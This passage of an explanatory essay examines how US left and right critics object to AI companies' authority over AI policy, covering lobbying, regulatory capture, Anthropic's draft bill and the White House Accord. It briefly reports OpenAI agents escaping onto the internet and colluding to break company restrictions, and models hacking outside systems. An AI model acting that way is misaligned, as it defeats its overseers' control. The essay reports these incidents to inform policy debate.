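# Left and Right Against Technology-Company Authority over AI Policy in the United States

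## Who makes AI policy in the United States, and the earlier alliance against large technology firms

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence. A mix of state laws, presidential orders, federal agency actions, and AI companies' promises about their own conduct governs the technology. Politicians on the left and right object that the companies and their leaders have too much power to decide, or strongly shape, the public rules for AI (here called "company authority").

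Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both make the objection, though they agree on little else. Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats. Bannon was an architect of Donald Trump's 2016 victory and now hosts "War Room", a podcast popular with Trump's supporters. At an event in September 2026 where both men spoke, Sanders said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI's development (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Bannon said the chief executives wanted the public to carry the risk, including bailouts, while they kept the gains. He also said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

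It is unclear how much such an agreement can achieve. Politicians who share the objection stopped Congress from banning state AI laws, but by December 2026 they had not passed a comprehensive federal AI law.

### Three separate attitudes

Fear of AI, dislike of large technology firms and rejection of company authority over AI policy are easily confused, but a person can hold any one of these attitudes without the other two.

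Fear of AI is the belief that the technology will do serious harm, from lost jobs to systems that escape human control. Some of the people who voice it run AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay in which he promised to rein in work on the most advanced systems and urged policymakers to require transparency and encourage outside audits. Shepard and Birnbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. These men are not enemies of large technology firms, and AI executives who tell legislators what to enact are using their influence over the rules.

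Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, is a plausible case of dislike without the rest. In October 2025 he held a hearing on allegations that Meta and Google had censored conservatives during Joe Biden's presidency. But Cruz also wants AI companies to be able to apply for waivers from federal regulations, and he wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. (Cruz could fairly answer that Congress would be making that choice, not the companies. The practical effect would still be to leave more to the companies' discretion.)

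The objection to company authority is about who decides AI policy, so people can share it whatever they think of the technology. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) assumes that the United States should lead in AI, and asks whether that leadership will answer to democratic institutions or rest with "a few private actors". Other critics treat talk of an AI apocalypse as industry hype, a view that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions, so they can distrust the companies without sharing the fear.

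Sanders mixes all of these, which is one reason people confuse them. At Georgetown University in November 2025, he said the fundamental issue "is not whether AI is good or bad, it is who controls it" (McCourt School of Public Policy, 2025). Ten months later he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, largely because of the danger he saw in it.

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 5% thought the people and organisations leading its development represented their interests. Together the two groups make up at most 60% of respondents, so at least 40% neither expected more harm than good nor thought those leading AI development represented them, though some of these respondents may have had no opinion.

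### Populism as a "thin" ideology

Journalists often describe Sanders and Bannon as populists. Many scholars start from the work of the political scientist Cas Mudde, who defined populism in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) as an ideology in which society is split into two homogeneous and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and politics should express the people's general will.

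Mudde calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it contains so few ideas of its own, whereas socialism and liberalism each include a view of how an economy or a state should work. If you know only that a politician is a populist, you know whom she blames but not what she would do about taxes, immigration or the ownership of data centres. She has to take those positions from another ideology, which Mudde (2021), in *Populism in Europe*, calls the "host ideology". The host determines whether a populist is on the left or the right. The Alternative for Germany joins populism to nativism, and Greece's SYRIZA joined it to a form of socialism. Bannon's host ideology is economic nationalism, while Sanders draws on a democratic-socialist tradition whose supporters want to limit private wealth. Both can therefore blame the same elite but want different things done about it.

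Mudde's definition of populism is an imperfect fit. He distinguishes the people from the elite on moral grounds, and wealth or power alone does not make someone part of the elite, so a billionaire can lead a populist movement. Much of what Sanders says, however, is about wealth and power as such. A pluralist (someone who thinks society consists of many groups with legitimate interests that must bargain) could also object to a few executives writing the rules for everybody else. Mudde himself lists scholars who reject the definition, and Schroeder (2020) says the "thin" view has become "something of an orthodoxy" and weighs it against a "thick" alternative. Still, Mudde's 2004 remark that it is often clearer what populists oppose than whom they mean by "the people" applies well to AI policy.

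### The routes to an AI rule

Sanders and Bannon also disagree about who should make the rules. Sanders wants Congress to legislate, while Bannon would rather have Trump act alone because he expects legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while". Whether either man can get his way depends on American procedure, which allows many people to block a policy.

A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, passage in the Senate and, normally, the president's signature. The Senate is the hardest step because its rules let opponents filibuster most bills, prolonging debate indefinitely unless three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, vote to end it. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents usually have two chances to do this, first when the majority tries to take up the bill and again on the bill itself.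 They no longer have to speak continuously and can simply signal an objection, so 41 senators can block a bill even if the House, the president and the other 59 senators support it.

A simple majority of senators could end the filibuster by setting a new precedent. Trump wanted Republicans to do that in 2026 to pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), but the 60-vote requirement was still in place that December.

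Reconciliation is the main way around the filibuster. This budget procedure limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a bill can pass with a simple majority (51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's). However, the Byrd rule bars provisions extraneous to the budget. If a senator's objection under that rule succeeds, the provision is struck and the rest of the bill proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* describes. A requirement to test AI models for safety would be hard to pass this way, since its purpose is not budgetary. Supporters of the moratorium, the 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, tried reconciliation, but the Senate removed their provision by 99 votes to 1.

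The president can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Reconciliation bills can also be vetoed. By 2017, presidents had vetoed four of the 25 reconciliation acts Congress had sent them, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*. The Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 Senate seats from 3 January 2027. That leaves them four short of 60 and 11 short of 67, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Trump will have the veto power until January 2029.

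An executive order appeals to Bannon because it requires no vote. It is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot create powers that the Constitution or a statute does not supply. Courts can review it, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Even a president who agreed with Bannon would therefore need existing legal authority to make companies submit their models for government approval.

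Agencies do the day-to-day work under laws Congress has passed. The important agencies for technology companies are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and deceptive business practices, and the Department of Justice, which can sue to enforce antitrust law.

State legislatures can act without waiting for Washington. In 2025, legislators in more than 40 states introduced about 250 bills on government use of AI alone, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). The threat to state AI laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, which requires the same votes as any other bill. Vague federal statutes favor the states, because courts start by assuming that a state's traditional powers survive unless Congress clearly meant otherwise, as the law firm Benesch points out.

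A president cannot preempt state law just by declaring it preempted. In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined that year to block state AI laws, Trump signed an order calling for a national framework that would forbid state laws that conflict with it. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* stresses that the order did not itself invalidate any state law. In it, Trump directed agencies to work on lawsuits against states, new guidance and conditions on federal funding. Speakers at a January 2026 webinar for state legislators thought the order would create administrative obstacles for states and would probably end up in court, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*.

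Finally, companies make voluntary commitments. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes all three companies and says that none of them took meaningful steps to back up its words. That is an opponent's judgment, but purely voluntary commitments do leave authority entirely with the company, because it writes the rule, judges whether it has kept it, and can drop it.

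### The antitrust alliance and its fracture

The left and right had joined forces against technology companies before AI became the issue. Both used antitrust law, which lets the government sue monopolists, challenge mergers and ask courts to break up companies.

The left and right joined the alliance against large technology firms for different reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accuses the firms of having "bulldozed competition" and hurt small businesses. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* reported in November 2025 that conservative lawmakers largely used antitrust to press complaints about speech. Some on the right had broader objections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, warns of a "concentration of capital, information, and political power", a criticism Warren could endorse.

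For a while the difference in motives did not matter much. In 2019 members of both parties on the House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Trump's Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, and Biden's continued the case. In June 2021 the Senate confirmed Lina Khan, a prominent critic of Amazon's market power, to the FTC by 69 votes to 28, with 21 Republicans in favour. The allies' main bill, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, with support from Cruz and Hawley, but never got a vote in the full Senate.

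In April 2025 Bannon still called Khan "one of the more important political figures in this country". By November Khan was helping to run the transition of Zohran Mamdani, the newly elected left-wing mayor of New York, and Bannon was demanding that the Department of Homeland Security investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Axios used the pair to illustrate its claim that the Trump administration's embrace of AI had broken the alliance. The administration preferred scrapping regulations to writing them. It had eased scrutiny of mergers, and that week the Justice Department had approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Technology companies had paid millions of dollars to settle disputes with Trump over content and had donated to his White House ballroom. The settlements and donations eased much of the right's anger over speech, which had been its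 main reason for joining the alliance.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Axios also cited a September 2025 ruling that disappointed those who wanted Google broken up, but a judge made that decision, and Trump's Justice Department had asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Several of the people quoted had lost influence under Trump, including a former Biden official at the FTC and a left-leaning antimonopoly campaigner. The FTC's spokesperson said the agency was still holding lawbreakers accountable "no matter how big or small".

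Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, is probably the most useful source on the shift because he was criticising his own side. He offered two explanations. The uncharitable one was that executives had ingratiated themselves with the White House and were "pulling the strings". The charitable one was that officials had concluded AI was so new and disruptive that they should pause and rethink technology regulation altogether. Only the uncharitable explanation attributes the shift to company authority, and the policy record that Axios described is consistent with either.

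The right as a whole did not follow the president either. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 a White House correspondent told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, with three of them united against the "tech accelerationists". In May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require government approval of the most powerful models before release. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view inside the White House was still to keep regulation light and knock down most state AI laws.

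Federal antitrust enforcement depends largely on officials the president appoints, so a president who changes position could badly weaken it. Senators are harder for a president to redirect. They rejected the moratorium in July 2025, four months before Axios declared that the old coalition had broken up.

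## How AI companies influence policy, and when influence becomes capture

Littlejohn's uncharitable explanation, that executives were pulling strings in the White House, is a charge of regulatory capture, which means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Anyone who makes the charge has to show how the companies got their way and why the public was worse off. Contact between companies and officials is not enough, because officials who wrote rules for AI without consulting anyone who builds it would probably write bad ones. A company's support for a rule is not enough either, because a company can sincerely want a rule that is also good for everyone else.

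### The channels of influence

AI companies have technical knowledge that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a federal testing institute examine their models before release. In return for its knowledge, a company gets an early hearing and some say over which risks officials take seriously. But officials may learn only what the company chooses to tell them. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An official who depended on OpenAI for information would have had no obvious way to learn this.

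Lobbying is better documented, because federal law makes lobbyists report their work every quarter. Lobbyists give policymakers arguments, information and suggested wording, and get regular access to them. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying of all kinds, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, which Fortune (2026) calculated as about one for every two members of Congress.

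The newer AI companies spend less on lobbying than the older giants, but their spending is rising quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million from April to June, 26% more than in the previous quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, about 18% more, both company records. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic had spent more by the end of June than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists had met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm.

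These disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, but companies do not have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. Meta's $5.9 million, for example, covers all of its federal lobbying that quarter. Spending also does not guarantee results. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was writing a federal AI bill, said large technology companies contacted her to push back "every single day". She continued with the bill. Lobbying distorts policy most when officials hear from one side every day and hardly ever from the other.

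A company can also give legislators a finished bill. This helps congressional staff, who are short of time and for whom technical law is slow to draft. It also lets the company choose the definitions and exemptions from which everyone else must bargain. A legislator can adopt those choices without noticing them, and the public may never learn where they came from, because Congress does not require members to disclose who drafted a bill.

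Industry figures sometimes take government posts, which gives officials colleagues who understand the business. Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, is a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI under him, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments. Trump's December 2025 order gave Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, the job of recommending a federal law to override state AI laws. Bannon told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive to the tech 'Broligarchs'". Even without being corrupt, officials from the industry may see the public interest as their former colleagues see it, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". A career history is weak evidence of capture on its own, though, since someone who knows the industry may also be harder to fool.

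Finally, companies offer voluntary commitments, which can take effect immediately because they need no vote. These commitments may also make a law seem less urgent, yet nobody outside the company can enforce them. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), argues that firms controlling the main models have acquired "quasi-governance roles" because their decisions about design, access and price have broad effects. When there is no law, a company's own policy determines who may use its model and for what purposes.

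AI developers, executives and investors also spend on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put their donations for the 2026 midterms at over $180 million.

### Three theories of why business wins

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry can use powers that only governments have, such as taxing people or banning a product, to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The few firms that gain have a strong reason to organise, while the millions of customers who bear the costs each lose too little to bother finding out. Politicians need votes and money, which the organised firms can supply. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". His evidence included American weight limits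 on trucks in the early 1930s, which were looser in states where farmers had many trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railways.

Stigler's theory gives reason to be suspicious of AI licensing. Complying with a licensing scheme costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so a large developer can absorb the cost and a newcomer may not be able to. But much of the AI industry has lobbied for fewer rules, which better fits the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's idea of "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets regulation weakened below what the public interest requires.

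Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how a rule that serves private interests can win respectable support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could not defend the law by saying that it enriched bootleggers, but they could publicly cite the Baptists' moral reasons. The bootleggers cared a great deal about the form of the law because they needed legal sellers to close. Baptists might have accepted an alcohol tax or a temperance campaign instead.

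Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. Andreessen has a financial interest in the debate too, since his firm profits if governments leave AI start-ups alone. People who use the theory as an accusation tend to forget that a company may gain from a safety rule that is nonetheless needed, just as bootleggers' support for a Sunday ban doesn't show whether the ban reduces drunkenness.

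In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain when business wins and when it loses. He argues that the outcome depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians. When salience is low, politicians gain nothing by mastering a technical subject, so they defer to the people who already know it. Managers then win through lobbying, seats on expert working groups and influence over how journalists frame the issue. When salience is high, politicians compete for votes on the issue, and the managers' expertise gives them much less influence.

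The 99–1 vote against the moratorium fits Culpepper's account and suggests that companies might still win less visible fights. Voters can follow a fight over whether states may regulate AI at all, but very few will follow one over who certifies the evaluators of AI models. A company that loses the first could recover much of what it lost in the second. Lobbying also grew as the subject became more prominent. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

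### Research on capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues reviewed models of capture from the social sciences, then interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked the experts what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and by what means.

Fifteen of the 17 interviewees described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen described advocacy, the category that includes lobbying. Ten described academic capture, in which researchers depend on the industry for money or resources, and nine described companies managing the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned cultural capture through the high status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned media capture. The outcomes the experts feared were mostly corrosive, meaning no regulation,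 weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Wei and colleagues recommended that governments build their own technical expertise and that AI researchers have funding independent of the industry.

The interviews help identify the mechanisms of influence, but 17 interviews cannot show how common each one is. The interviewees reported what they believed companies were doing, and an expert who already worries about capture will probably see more of it. The ranking of agenda-setting above advocacy is still notable because lobbying disclosures do not record agenda-setting.

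Later work has measured the more visible channels. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, analysed five years of lobbying records and found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, had reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The group says that the vast majority represented corporate interests and that the surge in lobbying "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The count supports the first claim much better than the second, because the filibuster and disagreements among legislators could have stopped a federal law even without the lobbyists.

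### The Anthropic draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. It concerned frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

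The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Many AI safety advocates, who might have been Anthropic's natural allies, were furious. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced that July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet standards and obtain licences, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at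 the lowest possible price point".

Hashim's second objection was about stopping a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. (The omission may matter less than it seems, because the department could not get an order at all without showing that the model threatened a disaster.)

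Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. This is probably the draft's most consequential feature, because it is so hard to get anything through the Senate.

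The company's position can be defended. Hashim himself thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on the risks of automated AI research. He also noted that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic, which gives the company an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. That arrangement would also protect other developers, as well as the public if a president used safety as a pretext for punishing a critic.

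Anthropic's explanations have changed. A spokesperson first said that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then wrote that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals as a bill, and that the company had shared the result with a few offices already working on the subject. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

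If the draft answered requests from congressional offices, the episode would look less like a company ambushing Congress. But the requests would also confirm that legislators depend on companies for drafting, which is how this channel of influence goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded by Cimino's point that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He replied that anyone who circulates a bill is showing what they would settle for, and that a weak first text can anchor the negotiations that follow.

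### The White House Accord

Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to Musk's SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, JD Vance, said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

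The Accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

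The deadlines are an improvement because journalists can check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also set their own internal standards. One of the task force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, so the Accord combines two of the ways companies gain influence.

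It is harder to say whether the Accord is a product of capture. The administration had favoured light regulation long before September and may have wanted this arrangement whatever the companies said. The signatories did not all want the same thing either. Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Under Culpepper's theory, one would expect self-regulation when the public is paying little attention, but the Accord followed a run of well-publicised AI safety failures. The companies and the White House may have hoped that it would reduce demand for a law, although the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and so does not rule one out.

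### Companies that ask for regulation

Amodei later asked for much more than the Accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. In the conservative National Review, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) said that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

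Sacks had been saying this for over a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. This is Stigler's argument about barriers to entry. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which the company had supported, spared developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer for the smallest firms, but it would not reassure a company just above the threshold.

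Sacks and the critics of Anthropic's draft bill made nearly opposite complaints. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules burdensome enough to hurt its competitors, whereas Hashim and Calvin thought its draft was too weak to restrain Anthropic itself. A company could be guilty of both at different times, but evidence for one accusation doesn't support the other.

Writers on the left and right have also attacked the executives' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through so much money. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regarded the executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection and complained that they talked like witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and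 a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), a conservative columnist, argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word, because industry does not need to capture regulations that it fathered and already "has custody" of.

The companies do have a respectable reason to ask for a law. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, so it may be willing to slow down only if a rule binds them too. Amodei takes the same view of countries. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports him saying that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China. However, a company short of cash would make the same request, so arguments about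 motive are rarely conclusive.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress can regulate the industry. When Amodei wrote on X that the coming months would be "an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would be advocating strong guardrails, Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up political committees to fund politicians. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He wanted a president and cabinet secretaries to break the "doom loop". The Anthropic draft supports his claim that executives write the laws, but the Senate's vote on the moratorium shows that Congress sometimes acts against the industry. His remedy also relies on the executive branch, where Bannon considers the White House's own technology office captive to the industry.

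Critics have also questioned Anthropic's credibility as a safety advocate. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Anthropic had defended the February decision by arguing that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors kept going. That argument is consistent with its case for a binding law, but it also amounts to conceding that the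 public could not rely on the voluntary promise.

### Telling capture from advocacy that serves the public

Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the change.

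By that standard, the Anthropic draft is an attempt at influence but not yet capture, because Congress has not adopted it. The case for calling it capture would be strong if a later law let evaluators certify themselves, legislators had taken that wording from the company, and nobody could give an independent reason for preferring self-certification to licences. For the Accord, the evidence does not yet show whether officials weakened terms because the companies objected or had wanted weak terms all along. Records of meetings and successive drafts might settle this. Either way, the Accord leaves the companies with a great deal of authority, so company authority can exist without capture.

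A company is also more believable when it keeps supporting a rule that has begun to lose it money than when it praises a bill with little chance of passing. Anthropic's request for a government power to block training could prove very expensive for the company, but so far Anthropic has lost little beyond some political goodwill.

Yandle's story suggests also asking, for each provision, who wants it in that particular form. Anthropic's proposals on developers' security do well on this test, since even Hashim praised them. The ban on the Commerce Department ever setting standards for evaluators does badly, because a person worried about catastrophic risk would have little reason to want it, while a company that expects to pay for evaluations would have an obvious reason.

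## What the left and the right object to: accountability and agency

To prove capture, a critic has to show that the public ended up with worse rules. Many opponents of company authority think they can object without showing this. They would question why Anthropic's lawyers were drafting an AI bill even if the bill were perfect.

In speeches, letters and books, critics on the left and the right make two arguments against technology companies' authority over AI policy. The accountability argument is about people who hold power without answering to anyone who can correct, punish or remove them. The agency argument is about people and communities who are losing the ability to make the decisions that shape their lives.

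### The accountability argument

Politicians seldom lay out their reasoning in steps, but the accountability argument goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders of AI companies make decisions that have serious consequences for the public.
2. Most of the people who bear those consequences can neither remove the leaders nor correct the decisions.
3. Anyone with that much power over other people should have to answer to somebody who can correct, punish or remove them.
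4. People who write the rules that bind them do not really answer to anyone under those rules.
5. Therefore, the leaders of AI companies should not write the public rules for AI.

Premise 4 is an old idea. James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that nobody may judge his own cause, because his interest would bias him. He admitted that legislators often do this when they vote on taxes or debts. Unlike technology companies, though, legislators can be voted out of office.

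The conclusion leaves companies free to testify, supply information and argue for the laws they want. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles with supporters on the left and the right, demands only that AI companies not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. It does not specify how much influence is undue, so even a lobbyist could probably agree to that demand sincerely.

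Both sides have good evidence for premise 1. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office cited an incident that became public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, Hawley cited internal Meta documents that had permitted chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Nobody outside these companies had a vote on how closely OpenAI watched its agents or on what Meta's chatbots could tell a child.

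Premise 2 is easier to attack. Customers can cancel a subscription, and shareholders can usually fire a chief executive, though not at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. But many of the people affected are neither customers nor shareholders. A novelist whose books are in the training data, for example, cannot get them out by refusing to use ChatGPT. Hawley complained that companies had trained their models on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times.

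The left and the right sound almost identical on this premise. Axios reported that the Trump allies who asked in May 2026 for powerful models to require government approval wrote that America had not become great "by allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Sanders, a socialist, asking whether Americans were comfortable with wealthy men shaping humanity's future "without any democratic input or oversight".

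The left and the right differ more over where the companies' power comes from. The left traces it to wealth. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders named Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel among the people pushing AI forward (Congressional Record, 2026). He said that four companies were spending some $670 billion on data centres that year, and that the investors wanted more wealth and power. If he is right, a regulator would solve only part of the problem, because the firms would still be rich enough to influence the regulator. This may be why his proposals reach so far into the companies themselves. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, published by his office, lists seats for workers on company boards, compulsory profit-sharing, a "robot tax" on firms that replace workers with machines, and a plan to more than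 double union membership.

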